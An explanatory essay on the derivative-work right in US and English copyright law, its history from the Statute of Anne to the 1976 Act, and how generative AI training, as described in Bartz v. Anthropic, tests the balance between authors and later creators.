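# The derivative-work right in copyright and whether generative AI upsets its balance between authors and later creators

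## What copyright covers and how a generative model uses existing works

Copyright gives authors exclusive rights over their works for a limited time. One of these, the derivative-work right, lets an author decide who may translate a novel, film it, abridge it or otherwise turn it into a new work. Later writers may still use the novel's ideas, facts and style, and in some circumstances its words. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images, sound or code on request, have reopened the question of where to draw the line between what authors control and what later creators may use, because developers build these systems by processing millions of existing works, many of them under copyright.

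American law rewards authors as a means of promoting "the Progress of Science and useful Arts", the purpose for which the Constitution allows Congress to grant copyrights. The Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991) that copyright secures authors their original expression but leaves others to "build freely upon the ideas and information" in a work. *When Does a Work Infringe the Derivative Works Right* (Cohen, 1999) describes the result as a balance between the author's interest in payment and the public's interest in access, and says that Congress and the courts have struggled to get that balance right throughout the history of American copyright.

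### Expression, ideas, facts and style

In Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night*, a woman looks back years later at the night her friend died. Copyright covers Bartz's sentences and also the story as she developed it in detail, including its particular characters, its scenes and the order in which one discovery leads to the next. A rival who reworded every sentence but kept those details would still be taking what lawyers call the book's expression.

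Copyright does not protect the premise, so anyone may write a novel about a woman who re-examines a friend's death. It does not protect real streets and events either, since a novelist who describes them did not create them. The stock devices of the thriller, such as the witness who lies or the memory that turns out to be wrong, are also unprotected.

Copyright protects more than a work's exact sentences but not its bare premise, and no formula determines where protected expression ends. In the leading American case, *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), a playwright sued over a film whose situation was much like that of her comedy, in which the children of a Jewish and an Irish family marry against their fathers' wishes. She lost. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that any play can be described in increasingly general terms, leaving out more incident each time, until the description covers only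 ideas that nobody can own. He doubted that anyone would ever find a general rule for the boundary, and courts still draw it case by case.

Copyright does not protect style. In *Generating Derivatives*, Bracha (2024) gives two reasons. Copyright covers particular works, such as a novel or a painting, while a style is something an observer pieces together from many works. A style is also too abstract to count as expression. He cites a 1972 decision by a federal court in Illinois, which observed that Picasso might own the copyright in his Cubist portrait of three women, but any other artist could paint three women in the Cubist style as long as they did not substantially copy his portrait.

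Copyright does not cover skill either. In the 1769 English case *Millar v. Taylor*, the court remarked that a man who learns how to write epics by reading an epic poem is free to write his own. Bracha relies on this remark to argue that a person who studies a copyrighted book, works out how to write such books and then writes one without reusing the original's expression has taken nothing that copyright covers, even if the new book competes with the old one.

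### What the owner controls

Section 106 of the US Copyright Act lists the copyright owner's exclusive rights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) summarises them as the rights to reproduce the work, distribute it, perform it publicly, display it publicly and prepare derivative works. For Bartz, these rights cover printing *The Lost Night*, selling new copies, reading it aloud to a paying audience, displaying its pages publicly, and making or licensing a film of it. She can license each right separately, and a novelist may well sell film rights to one company and German rights to another.

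Section 101 of the Act, in govinfo's official text of *Title 17*, defines a derivative work as "a work based upon one or more preexisting works". Its examples include translations, musical arrangements, dramatizations, film versions, art reproductions, abridgments and condensations, as well as "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted". Revisions and annotations also qualify if, as a whole, they amount to an original work of authorship. The derivative-work right has had this general form only since 1976; early American copyright covered little beyond reprinting.

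Read by itself, "based upon" is very broad. A hostile review is based on the book it reviews, and a thriller is in a sense based on *The Lost Night* if its author had that book in mind from the first page. In its guide for working writers, *What is “Derivative Work” in the Digital Age?* (2024), Authors Alliance asks whether quoting from someone else's book makes one's own book a derivative of it. Courts have limited the phrase mainly through the test for infringement, which applies to derivative works just as it does to plain copies.

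### Infringement and fair use

To win an infringement suit, an owner must prove that the copyright is valid and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. Proving copying involves two questions that are easy to confuse.

One is whether the defendant copied at all. A writer who had never come across *The Lost Night* and independently wrote something like it would not infringe. Copying can be hard to prove when both sides drew on a common source, as happened in a dispute between Thomson Reuters, the owner of the legal database Westlaw, and ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that was building a rival search tool with AI. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a judicial decision and often follow the judge's wording. ROSS's contractors had used headnotes to write questions for training its system. The trial judge compared 2,830 headnotes with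 both the contractors' questions and the original decisions. For 2,243 of them, he found that the question was so close to the headnote, and so far from the decision's wording, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

The other question is whether the defendant took enough protected expression to make the two works substantially similar. A court first sets aside the parts of the earlier work that anyone may use, such as ideas, facts and stock scenes, and then compares the rest with the later work. There is no fixed threshold for the number of words or percentage of pages taken. An exact copy of a whole book meets the test automatically, but a film of the book with new dialogue and a rearranged plot might not.

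A derivative work, too, must be substantially similar to the original to infringe. In *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984), a playwright who believed that the film *E.T.* drew on her musical argued otherwise, but the federal appeals court for the western states rejected her argument. The U.S. Copyright Office cites decisions from several other appeals courts that agree. This now matters for AI because some plaintiffs have tried to use the derivative-work right against systems whose output resembles no particular work of theirs.

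Even a substantial taking may be lawful. Fair use is a defence that judges developed and that Congress wrote into section 107 of the Act in 1976. The defendant has to prove it, and a court must consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the new use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the work used;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
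4. the effect of the use on the market for the original, or on its value.

Courts weigh the four factors together in light of copyright's purpose, rather than counting how many favor each side, and they may consider other circumstances too. The fourth factor most directly concerns displacement, the risk that buyers or licensees will choose the new work instead of the original.

### One novel's path through a language model

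Court records rarely show what an AI company does with a single book, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) contains a detailed account for Bartz's *The Lost Night*. Bartz and two other authors had sued Anthropic, the company behind the AI system Claude.

Early in 2021 one of Anthropic's founders downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 pirated titles. The company later took at least five million copies from a pirate site called Library Genesis and at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. These collections held three copies of Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* between them. In 2024 Anthropic began buying printed books instead, often second-hand, and spent many millions of dollars on them. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. They scanned Bartz's novel too, so the company held both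 pirated and purchased versions in what it called a research library.

Engineers chose sets of books from this library for training, the process that turns a body of text into a working model. For each chosen book, Anthropic made another copy to work from, then a cleaned copy without page numbers and running heads, and then a version in tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. It copied the token version repeatedly during training. The company conceded that it could not practicably estimate the total number of copies.

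The model itself is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. They start out random, and the function produces gibberish. To improve it, the training software takes a passage, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, compares the prediction with what the author actually wrote, and shifts the weights slightly so that the right token becomes more probable. For a passage of tokens w₁, w₂, … , w_T, the aim is to make this sum as large as possible:

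log p(w₂ | w₁) + log p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + … + log p(w_T | w₁, … , w_T₋₁)

Here p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) is the probability that the model, with its current weights, assigns to the third token given the first two. The author's exact sequence of words is therefore the target at every step.

The U.S. Copyright Office illustrates training with a speech from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training on it raises the probability of "people" after "There are few". But the developer also trains the model on other books, including one by the children's author Lemony Snicket with a sentence that starts "There are few sights sadder". Training on that sentence adjusts the same weights to make "sights" more likely. After billions of such adjustments to fit many writers' work, the model mostly retains general patterns in how English sentences continue. Models can also memorise particular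 passages, though how often they do so is disputed.

When a user types a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token it could produce next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A model given "Twinkle twinkle" will most likely continue with "little star", but it can also produce a chapter that nobody has written before when asked for a thriller about an old friend's death. Image generators also depend on weights that their developers fitted to existing works, though many of them make an image by starting from random visual noise and removing it in stages, guided by a caption.

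According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic came to value books like the plaintiffs' most highly as training data. It valued them for their creative expression, because customers wanted Claude to write as well as such authors do. The company could have done without these books, at greater cost, by paying staff writers for examples of good prose or by running more training.

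### Three places where a claim can attach

An author in Bartz's position can object to the copy made for training, the model or its output. Each objection raises different legal questions, and different people are often responsible, since one organisation may assemble a dataset, a second train a model on it and a third sell a product that runs on the model.

A developer training a generative model may copy a whole book word for word. The U.S. Copyright Office regards this as a clear case for the reproduction right, whatever happens to the copy afterwards. On that view, the developer's main defence is fair use. Bracha argues that the claim fails before fair use is considered, because a copy nobody reads, made only to extract patterns, takes no expression in the sense that matters to copyright.

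A claim that a model itself infringes has to show that its weights contain protected expression. The plaintiffs in Bartz v. Anthropic contended that Anthropic's models held "compressed" copies of their books, and the court assumed this without deciding it. The U.S. Copyright Office's view is that the answer depends on the model and the work. Weights that retain substantial protected expression from a book may, in its view, infringe the reproduction right or the derivative-work right, while weights that hold only general patterns do not. The question is important because developers distribute some models publicly, and every download copies the weights.

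A court can compare a model's output with an author's work for substantial similarity, as it would with two human writers. Output that reproduces pages of the novel *The Lost Night* probably infringes, and the derivative-work right is at issue if the output turns the novel into a screenplay. The plaintiffs in Bartz made no such claim about Claude's output and did not allege that it had ever given a user an infringing copy of their books. Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public. The court nonetheless accepted that Claude could help less capable writers produce competing books of similar quality.

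Copyright divides control over a work between its first author and the later creators who learn from it. A generative model may not fit either role, because it learns from nearly all authors at once and writes for anyone who asks. The reader in *Millar v. Taylor* was one man learning from one poem, and he could use what he learned only as fast as he could write. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS, and Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Unlike a generative model, however, ROSS's system only found passages in existing judicial decisions and wrote nothing of its own.

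## How authors gained control over translations, abridgments and adaptations, 1710 to 1976

In 1710 the British Parliament passed the first copyright statute, the Statute of Anne. It gave the owner of a new book "the sole liberty of printing and reprinting" it for fourteen years. The owner was the author or, more often, a bookseller who had bought the manuscript. The statute did not mention translations, abridgments or stage versions. Authors gained control over these one kind at a time, as judges changed their view of what counted as a new book and legislatures added to the list of protected versions. In 1976 the United States became the first country to replace such a list with a general derivative-work right.

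### Abridgments under the Statute of Anne

London booksellers had petitioned Parliament for a law against unauthorised reprinting. Some authors wanted protection against abridgments too. In a 1704 essay, Daniel Defoe complained that whenever a large book came out, some bookseller would hire a hack to shorten it, and readers would buy the summary for four shillings instead of the original for twenty. He thought only the book's owner should have the right to abridge it. His complaint is an early form of the argument from displacement, but the statute Parliament passed in 1710 did not mention abridgments.

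An abridgment of Defoe's own *Robinson Crusoe* went on sale within weeks of the novel's publication in 1719. The novel's publisher, William Taylor, threatened to prosecute, but Deazley (2010), in *The Statute of Anne and the Great Abridgement Swindle*, found no evidence that he ever did. In 1722 several well-established booksellers published a shortened version of all three *Crusoe* volumes, which they reissued in 1724, 1726 and 1733. When John Stone and Richard King abridged *Gulliver's Travels* in 1727, they told readers that the original was too expensive at eight shillings and sixpence, and that prominent men in the trade had long abridged costly books.

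Owners may have put up with this because the statute did not cover abridgments, or because lawsuits were slow and unpredictable. Deazley looks for an answer in the printing privileges that the Crown granted for individual books. Of the twenty-five from Queen Anne's reign, only seven forbade abridgments or translations as well as reprints. One of these went to the University of Oxford in 1703 for Clarendon's history of the English Civil War, probably because a rival had just abridged the first volume. Owners who wanted this protection evidently knew how to ask for it, so Parliament may have left abridgments out of the statute on purpose. Deazley thinks nobody can be certain. But in 1737, after lobbying by the book trade, the House of Commons considered a bill to ban unauthorised abridgments and translations for three years after publication. The bill failed, but it would have been pointless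 if the statute already banned them.

Some contrary evidence comes from the first lawsuit under the statute, *Tonson v. Baker* (1710), which Sag describes in *fair use history*, a summary of his article *The Pre-History of Fair Use* (2011). The bookseller Jacob Tonson admitted that his rival's book was not identical to his own but argued that it was the same in substance, and he obtained a temporary order against it. The court had heard only Tonson's side, however, so the order is weak evidence of how judges would have decided the question after a full argument.

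Translations came before the courts in *Burnet v. Chetwood* (1721), which concerned an English edition of a Latin treatise. According to Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Gyles v. Wilcox (1741)*, the Lord Chancellor, Lord Macclesfield, sympathised with the defendant's argument that a translation did not infringe, but banned the book anyway because it contained "strange notions" that he thought could do little harm in Latin but should not circulate in English. Later lawyers treated his remark about translation as authority that translators did not need the author's permission.

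### Gyles v Wilcox and the fair abridgment

The leading case on abridgments, *Gyles v Wilcox* (1741), concerned Sir Matthew Hale's *Pleas of the Crown*, a treatise on criminal law that Fletcher Gyles and two partners had published in two volumes in July 1736. The following month Theodore Barlow, a barrister working for the rival bookseller John Wilcox, began cutting it down for students. He aimed for no more than a quarter of the original length and left out much of the history.

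Gyles sued in 1737, claiming that Wilcox's book repeated most of Hale's treatise word for word. Wilcox replied that it omitted whole chapters and contained others that were not in Hale. He said that booksellers had been abridging and translating one another's books since 1710, and that he had never understood the statute to forbid it. Barlow argued that no one would have proposed the failed bill of 1737 to ban abridgments if the law already banned them. He had stopped work while the bill was before Parliament.

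Wilcox's side also urged Lord Hardwicke, by then Lord Chancellor, to read the statute narrowly because it created a monopoly. Hardwicke refused. Parliament had meant to reward authors for "their pains and labour", he said, and a bookseller could not escape the statute by cutting pieces out of a book and reprinting the rest. He called such a book "colourably shortened", meaning that the cuts were a disguise. But he allowed "a real and fair abridgement", which he regarded as a new book.

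Hardwicke reasoned that a genuine abridger put his own "invention, learning, and judgment" into the work and that the result was often extremely useful, so stopping all abridgments would be "of mischievous consequence". According to one of the two printed reports of the case, he also stressed that Parliament had passed the statute to encourage learning. The court had to decide whether the second book was really the same book as the first. Hardwicke considered this a question of fact and sent it to a court official, with two lawyers to help him. Wilcox's book was judged a fair abridgment, and the court lifted its temporary ban.

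A dispute from the year before shows what Hardwicke meant by a disguise. James Hodges had turned a three-volume life of Peter the Great into one volume. According to the original publisher, Hodges had kept almost the same words and dropped some official papers to sell the book for less. Hardwicke halted sales until a full hearing, which never took place, and later described the book as "an evasive abridgment".

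Gyles lost his case, and readers who could not afford two volumes of Hale gained a cheaper book. Booksellers as a group still benefited, because Hardwicke had confirmed that the statute covered more than exact reprints. The legal scholars Robert Burrell and Allison Coleman, whom Deazley quotes, consider this the more important part of the decision. They argue that a literal reading would have let owners sue only over reprinting, and that judges who began by condemning disguised copies went on to extend copyright well beyond reprinting.

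Samuel Johnson had already defended abridgers in 1739, when booksellers sued his employer, the publisher of the *Gentleman's Magazine*, over extracts from a clergyman's sermons. Johnson admitted that an abridgment might reduce the owner's profits, but he thought the public gained more than the owner lost. Hardly anyone would buy or read the forty-four volumes of the Royal Society's *Transactions*, he argued, while many read them in abridged form. Another magazine later abridged Johnson's own *Rasselas*, and the booksellers who owned the novel went to court in *Dodsley v. Kinnersley* (1761). The judge, Sir Thomas Clarke, refused to intervene, mainly because the owners had already published an abstract in a newspaper and he did not see how another could hurt them.

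### The German translation of Uncle Tom's Cabin

Early American copyright followed the British model. An Act of 1790 gave authors the right to print, reprint, publish and sell their books, maps and charts. In 1802 Congress gave engravers broader protection by forbidding anyone to copy a print "by varying, adding to, or diminishing from the main design". *The Quest for a Sound Conception of Copyright's Derivative Work Right* (Samuelson, 2013) identifies this provision as the earliest forerunner of the modern derivative-work right. Parliament had protected English engravers in similar words since 1735, but neither country gave writers an equivalent right.

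American judges also inherited Hardwicke's rule, though some of them disliked it. Justice Joseph Story ruled against an abridgment of George Washington's letters in *Folsom v. Marsh* (1841). Six years later, in *Story v. Holcombe*, Justice John McLean considered an abridgment of a legal treatise written by Story, who had died in 1845. McLean grudgingly accepted that an abridgment made in good faith did not infringe. Duke University Libraries' *How fair use was born* points out that McLean did so while admitting that the abridgment was a market substitute for the original. He still held that roughly the first third of the abridgment copied too much and infringed.

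The most famous dispute of the period was over a German translation of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, which sold more than 300,000 copies in the year after its publication in March 1852. Harriet Beecher Stowe hired a German scholar to translate her novel for Pennsylvania's large German-speaking population. A few weeks before that edition was due, a Philadelphia newspaper publisher, F. W. Thomas, began printing a different German translation in instalments. Stowe sued him in March 1853. Thomas admitted that he did not have her permission but said he did not need it.

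According to Bracha's (2008) *Commentary on Stowe v. Thomas 1853*, Stowe's lawyers mostly tried to fit translation into the existing law. They said a good translator tries to convey the author's exact thoughts and manner, and any change is a failure, so a translation is the same book with different signs on the page. Towards the end they argued, more boldly, that the real test of infringement was whether the author suffered an injury. They said a good German version would take English sales from readers who knew both languages and would buy whichever was cheaper, while a bad one would damage Stowe's reputation among people who could read only German.

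Thomas's lawyers answered that nobody uses the word "copy" to mean a translation. They argued that translating a novel took talent and that no two translators would produce the same text. They admitted that Thomas's version had hurt sales of Stowe's authorised translation, but said this was because the authorised one had "less genius". The *New York Weekly Tribune*, which supported Stowe, also thought Thomas's translation was better.

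Justice Robert Grier of the Supreme Court, sitting as a trial judge, decided for Thomas. He wrote that a copy had to be a transcript of the author's language. He had once seen Robert Burns's poems translated into French prose, and he thought it would be ridiculous to call that a copy of Burns. He asked whether the later book was a new work "requiring invention, learning and judgment", wording close to Hardwicke's in 1741. Contemporaries noticed that Grier also actively enforced the Fugitive Slave Act, which Stowe's novel attacked, but his reasoning on copyright was conventional for its time.

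Stowe thus lost the German-speaking market to anyone who could translate her book. The *Tribune* had expected this. The law allowed abridgments, which could compete directly with the original, so it could hardly forbid a translation for people who mostly could not read the original. The paper still thought the law unjust, arguing that the book was Stowe's work and that she ought to set the terms on which others enjoyed it, in any language.

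### The argument from the author's profits

Legal writers had begun to take the same view before Stowe sued. In 1847 George Ticknor Curtis, who wrote the only substantial American copyright treatise of the time, argued that an author was entitled to the profits of a book in every form that reproduced it. Hardwicke had judged abridgments by what the abridger contributed, but Curtis judged them by what the author lost. He wrote that however much learning went into an abridgment, its publisher took profits from material that belonged to somebody else.

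This argument reached England through Walter Copinger's *The Law of Copyright* (1870), which became the standard English work. Deazley's *Commentary on Copinger's Law of Copyright* (2008) shows that Copinger copied many passages from Curtis without acknowledgement, including parts of his case against unauthorised abridgments. Copinger thought an injured author would take no comfort in hearing that the man who took his work had shown talent in doing so.

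In 1878 a Royal Commission recommended that Parliament give novelists control over stage adaptations of their work. Novelists had complained that theatres could stage their stories without paying them, and the commissioners thought it unjust that when one man had invented a story, another "should be able to reap part of the harvest". They also wanted to end unauthorised abridgments for the whole term of copyright, because even a fair one could damage the original's sales. A summary may well replace a novel, but a play usually does not, so the case for control over plays rested instead on the belief that the author had earned the story's profits wherever they arose.

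Parliament gave copyright owners control over abridgments in the Copyright Act of 1911. Publishers of cheap digests lost a freedom that the courts had recognised since 1741. David Vaver, a historian whom Deazley cites, connects the change with the position of authors. Judges and politicians found it harder to dismiss authors' losses once writing for money had become respectable and more writers depended on royalties.

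### Translations, plays and films in American law

In 1870 Congress overturned the result in *Stowe v. Thomas* through a general revision of the copyright statute, which provided that "authors may reserve the right to dramatize or to translate their own works". Bracha found little evidence of why Congress did this. He suspects that the odd word "reserve" came from a British Act of 1852, under which an author who wanted to control translations had to print a notice on the title page. The American Act did not explain how to reserve these rights, but an author who did not reserve them left the book open to any translator or playwright.

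In an 1879 treatise, Eaton Drone argued that authors had the right to control translations even without the new statute. He devoted a section to attacking Grier's decision, arguing that literary property lay in the substance of a work as well as its language, and that a translator took another person's whole creation and put it in "new dress". In 1891 Congress removed the remaining restrictions on the translation right, and translators now needed a licence.

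In *Kalem v. Harper* (1911), the Supreme Court held that an author's right to dramatise a novel covered film. In 1907 the Kalem Company had hired a writer to turn Lew Wallace's novel *Ben-Hur* into a scenario, from which it made a short silent film without buying the rights. The publisher, Harper Brothers, sued. Kalem argued that its pictures used Wallace's ideas and not his words. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered that actors can tell a story through action as well as speech, so the film was a dramatisation, which Congress had reserved to the author. Harper did not need to claim the idea of a chariot race, because Kalem had taken the story as Wallace told it. Kalem did not show the film itself, but Holmes held it responsible because it had advertised the film to exhibitors for this use.

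The decision meant that film companies had to pay for novels still in copyright. But Congress amended the law in 1912, partly to limit what producers could owe for adapting works that were not plays, according to the copyright scholar William Patry (cited in Deneau, 2013, *The Historical Development and Misplaced Justification for the Derivative Work Right*).

By then Congress had passed another general revision, the Copyright Act of 1909, which set out different rights for different kinds of work. Writers could control translations of their literary works and "any other version thereof". Novelists could control plays based on their novels, and playwrights could control novels based on their plays. Composers had the right to arrange or adapt their music, and artists the right to complete and execute their models and designs. Together, these provisions gave authors and composers most of the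 rights they could sell at the time. The wording for literary works was broad enough for courts to apply it to adaptations it did not name.

Other countries moved the same way through the Berne Convention of 1886, an international treaty on authors' rights. In its present form, the Convention requires member states to let authors control translations, adaptations, musical arrangements and film versions. Many countries had earlier given authors a translation right that expired if no authorised translation appeared within a set period, such as ten years. Authors whose books sold abroad gained most from the removal of such limits, at the expense of foreign publishers who had translated them without paying. The United States did not join until 1989. Like the 1909 Act and current English law, the Convention lists particular kinds of version.

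### The general right of 1976

Congress amended the 1909 Act repeatedly, mainly to deal with new technologies and international developments, but did not revise it as a whole until 1976 (Patry, *Copyright Law and Practice*, 1994). The Act's section on authors' rights was more than a thousand words long. When the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, began publishing proposals for a new Act in 1961, simplifying that section was one of his main aims.

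Samuelson traces the derivative-work right through the successive drafts, and her account makes it look less like a deliberate grant of power than one might expect. The drafters first needed a short term for translations, arrangements and similar works so that they could say when these could have copyrights of their own. They chose "derivative work" and defined it in a 1963 draft. The owner's control over such works was then part of the right to make copies. When a 1964 bill made that control a separate right, the drafters used the same term and definition for it. The Register conceded that the right to make copies was probably already broad enough to cover adaptations, but thought that leaving out a separate right would cause confusion.

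The definition in the 1963 draft included indexes and summaries, which made sense when it only determined whether their authors could have copyrights. But once the same definition also applied to the new exclusive right, a scholar who compiled an index to somebody else's book might infringe. The drafters therefore removed both words, a change that may matter for summaries written by AI.

Interest groups also asked for changes. The drafters added "fictionalization" for one participant, who wanted it on the list because film and television contracts often mentioned it, and "condensation" for two publishers' associations. They rejected a request from a lawyer for textbook publishers to widen the definition to cover answer sheets for tests. Samuelson found no evidence that Congress intended to extend the right without limit. She reads the catch-all at the end of the definition as covering only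 kinds of work closely related to the nine examples before it.

Even on her reading, owners gained, because every author now had the same right over every kind of derivative work. Under the 1909 Act, what an artist or composer could control had depended on the kind of work. The change hurt people who might later adapt works in ways that no statute had named, because they could no longer assume that an unlisted use was allowed.

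### Why historians disagree about the change

Bracha attributes this change to a shift in what Americans thought an author owned. Around 1800 they understood copyright as the book trade's right to print a particular text, with a little protection against disguised copies. By 1900 lawyers thought of a work as something that existed apart from its exact words, and of copyright as a claim to whatever that work could earn. He also gives an economic reason. A national book market had developed by 1850, and before then few translations had been worth a lawsuit.

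Sag thinks the early law was broader than this suggests, because from 1741 judges distinguished fair abridgments from unfair ones. In the abstract of his 2011 article, as Digital Scholarship reproduces it, he finds in the older cases "a half-formed notion of the derivative right". Judges would stop an unauthorised version to protect sales of the original, but they did not treat the market for versions as the author's. He sees the change in *Folsom v. Marsh*, where Story treated derivatives as valuable in themselves. Owners used to suppressing competing versions then began to claim the right to make versions for its own sake.

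Sag's account fits the *Rasselas* case well, because Clarke asked whether the abridgment could hurt the owners, but it fits less well with the legal textbooks that summarised English judges' decisions. Robert Maugham, a strong supporter of authors' rights, wrote in 1828 that a genuine abridgment was lawful however much it injured the original's sales. Richard Godson wrote in 1840 that a court could not consider whether the abridgment had done harm. McLean evidently understood the rule in much the same way.

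The translation right is also hard to explain as protection for the original, since most people who bought *Uncle Tom's Cabin* in German would not have bought it in English. To give Stowe that market, Congress had to accept something like Curtis's argument that she had earned it, and here Bracha's explanation is stronger. Displacement explains the law on abridgments better. Defoe complained in 1704 that abridgments displaced the original, and the Royal Commission wanted to ban them mainly for that reason.

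Samuelson doubts that early judges were interested only in literal copying. She thinks they allowed abridgments and translations because the people who made them did creative work and helped spread knowledge. Hardwicke's reasons support her. Grier's opinion can be quoted for either side, since he insisted that a copy must be a transcript but also asked how much thought had gone into the new work.

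Deneau argues that authors had a derivative-work right long before 1976, because Congress had protected prints against variations since 1802, translations and dramatisations since 1870, and many other versions since 1909. Courts had also generally treated substantial copying as infringement, whatever its form. Deneau concludes that the separate right adds nothing and that Congress should repeal it. The argument is persuasive for novelists, who controlled "any other version" of their books from 1909. It is weaker for the period before 1870, because Deneau has to treat translations and abridgments as exceptions, and those were the versions that authors and publishers fought over most often.

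### Whether the compromise was ever agreed

People who call copyright a compromise between authors and later creators may mean a deal or a balance that developed over time. Some deals did cover particular kinds of version. The bill of 1737 would have given owners control over abridgments and translations for only three years. In 1852, Parliament created a translation right to carry out a treaty with France. It lasted five years and lapsed unless the author published an authorised translation promptly. The American Act of 1870 required authors to reserve their rights. These limits on authors' rights left later writers some freedom, but the limits on the translation right gradually disappeared.

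Hardwicke devised the rule on abridgments without negotiation, to decide a dispute between two booksellers, and other judges followed it for a century. Congress left little record of why it reversed the rule on translations.

The 1976 Act comes closest to a general settlement. Bills to replace the 1909 Act had failed since the 1920s, and the Copyright Office went over its drafts with publishers, lawyers and other interested groups before Congress passed one. Barbara Ringer, Register of Copyrights when the Act passed, is quoted in the Wikipedia article *United States Copyright Act of 1976* as calling it "a balanced compromise" that favoured authors and creators "in almost every instance". But fair use came from the courts, and the derivative-work right from an effort to shorten the statute.

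Sag and Bracha agree more about fair use than about the early cases. Sag argues that Hardwicke could read the Statute of Anne broadly because he also allowed fair abridgments. Bracha, in an article that Duke University Libraries summarises, similarly argues that nineteenth-century American judges were more willing to expand copyright because they could still excuse uses that seemed valuable. Even so, the expansion restricted later writers. In 1853 Thomas needed no excuse for translating Stowe, because a translation was not a copy. Today an American who translates a copyrighted novel without permission has to rely on fair use, and according to the Duke article, judges are unlikely to accept that defence even if nobody else has published a translation.

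## What the derivative-work right gives each side, and whether it is justified

Andrea Bartz can refuse to let anyone film or translate her novel *The Lost Night*, or can set a price for permission, unless the new version is a fair use. The copyright expires seventy years after her death, and anyone may then film, translate or continue the book without permission.

Other writers do not have to wait that long to use a plot theme or real events. Abramowicz (2005), in *A Theory of Copyright's Derivative Right and Related Doctrines*, mentions two 1998 Hollywood films about asteroids hitting the earth. Neither film's makers needed permission from the other's. American television networks produced three dramas about Amy Fisher, a Long Island teenager who shot her lover's wife. At least four films have used the plot of *Les Liaisons dangereuses*, an eighteenth-century French novel that is out of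 copyright.

Abramowicz also imagines a law under which the first author in a genre controlled the whole genre, so that J. K. Rowling might owe royalties to J. R. R. Tolkien. He expects such a law would cut the number of new works to perhaps a tenth of today's number. He regards a ban on writing in a genre as a plain violation of free speech.

The boundary is harder to find when a new work refers to an old one without retelling it. According to the House committee report on the 1976 Act, which Samuelson quotes, an infringing derivative must "incorporate a portion of the copyrighted work in some form". The committee thought a detailed commentary on a book, or a piece of music inspired by a novel, would not normally infringe.

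Some courts have applied the right more broadly than this suggests. *Why the U.K. Adaptation Right Is Superior to the U.S. Derivative Work* (Goold, 2014) lists decisions that applied it to a quiz book about the television comedy *Seinfeld*, computer chips that sped up a video game, and pictures cut out of an art book and mounted on ceramic tiles. Another appeals court later disagreed about the tiles, and in 2002 it decided that a collectors' guide to a line of soft toys was not a derivative work, because a guide does not recast or adapt the things it describes.

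### Who owns a derivative work

Section 103 of the Copyright Act divides the ownership of a derivative work. A studio that buys the film rights to a novel owns the copyright in what it adds, such as new dialogue and music, but not in the novel. The film also does not extend the novel's copyright term.

The same rule applies when the original is out of copyright. A translator who puts *Les Liaisons dangereuses* into English today owns her English sentences, so others may translate the French again but may not copy her translation. Justice Holmes wrote in 1903 that others are free to copy the original but not the copy. Shipley (2018), in *Derivative Works and Making Sense of the Maxim*, observes that when the original is still in copyright, an adaptation may have its own copyright if its author had permission, but infringes if not.

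Someone who adapts a work without permission can be denied copyright even in what he adds. In the 1980s the writer Timothy Anderson wrote a thirty-one-page outline for a fourth *Rocky* film, using Sylvester Stallone's characters. Stallone later made a *Rocky IV* that was quite similar, and Anderson sued. Stallone replied that the outline infringed the copyright in his characters and therefore had no copyright of its own. The court agreed in 1989, and Anderson received nothing. Samuelson notes that this American rule departs from the international norm.

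Even an adapter who had permission may later lose the right to use the work, as happened to the owners of Alfred Hitchcock's *Rear Window* in *Stewart v. Abend* (1990). Hitchcock and the actor James Stewart had bought the film rights to a short story by Cornell Woolrich. American copyright then ran for two terms, and Woolrich had promised to renew his copyright and let them use the story for the second term, but he died before he could do so. His executor renewed the copyright and sold the rights to Sheldon Abend, a literary agent, who sued when the film's owners re-released it. The Supreme Court held that the promise had lapsed with Woolrich's death and that the re-release infringed. The owners kept their copyright in everything Hitchcock had added, but they could not show the film without also showing Woolrich's story.

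Renewal affects only works from before 1978, but the division of ownership in the case still holds. Stewart's side had warned that the public might lose access to good films if a story's owner could block them. The Court answered that the Act allows an author to keep a work from the public while the copyright lasts.

### Whether authors need the income from adaptations

Scholars usually justify the derivative-work right as an incentive to write. The copyright scholar Paul Goldstein made this argument in 1983, using the example of *Gone with the Wind*. Control over reprints gave Margaret Mitchell and her publisher a reason to invest time and money in the novel. Control over translations and films, he argued, let them match that investment to the returns they expected from all markets, not just bookshops. In 1945 Zechariah Chafee, a Harvard law professor, had stated the broader principle that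 an author should control every channel through which the work, or any fragment of it, reaches the market, though he thought there should be some limits.

To see when Goldstein's argument works, suppose that a novel costs its author 100 to write, including her time, and that a studio would pay 40 for a film licence.

| Expected sales | Gain or loss without the film licence | Gain or loss with it | What the licence changes |
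|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +20 | +60 | Nothing: she writes the novel anyway |
| 80 | −20 | +20 | She writes the novel only because of the licence |
| 50 | −50 | −10 | Nothing: she does not write it |

On these figures, the licence affects whether the novel gets written only if the author expects sales of at least 60 but less than 100. An author who expects 120 would write the novel anyway, so the licence just earns her more. The same right also lets her stop others from writing sequels.

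Critics of the right believe that few works fall into the middle group. Bracha argues that a commercially successful work will typically recover its costs without control over spin-offs, while an unsuccessful one has few spin-offs to sell, since there is little demand for action figures from a film that flopped. Abramowicz makes a similar point about John Grisham, whose thrillers are likely to become films but sell so well as books that he would probably have written most of them without the film money. He might even have written more, because he would have had less reason to take time off.

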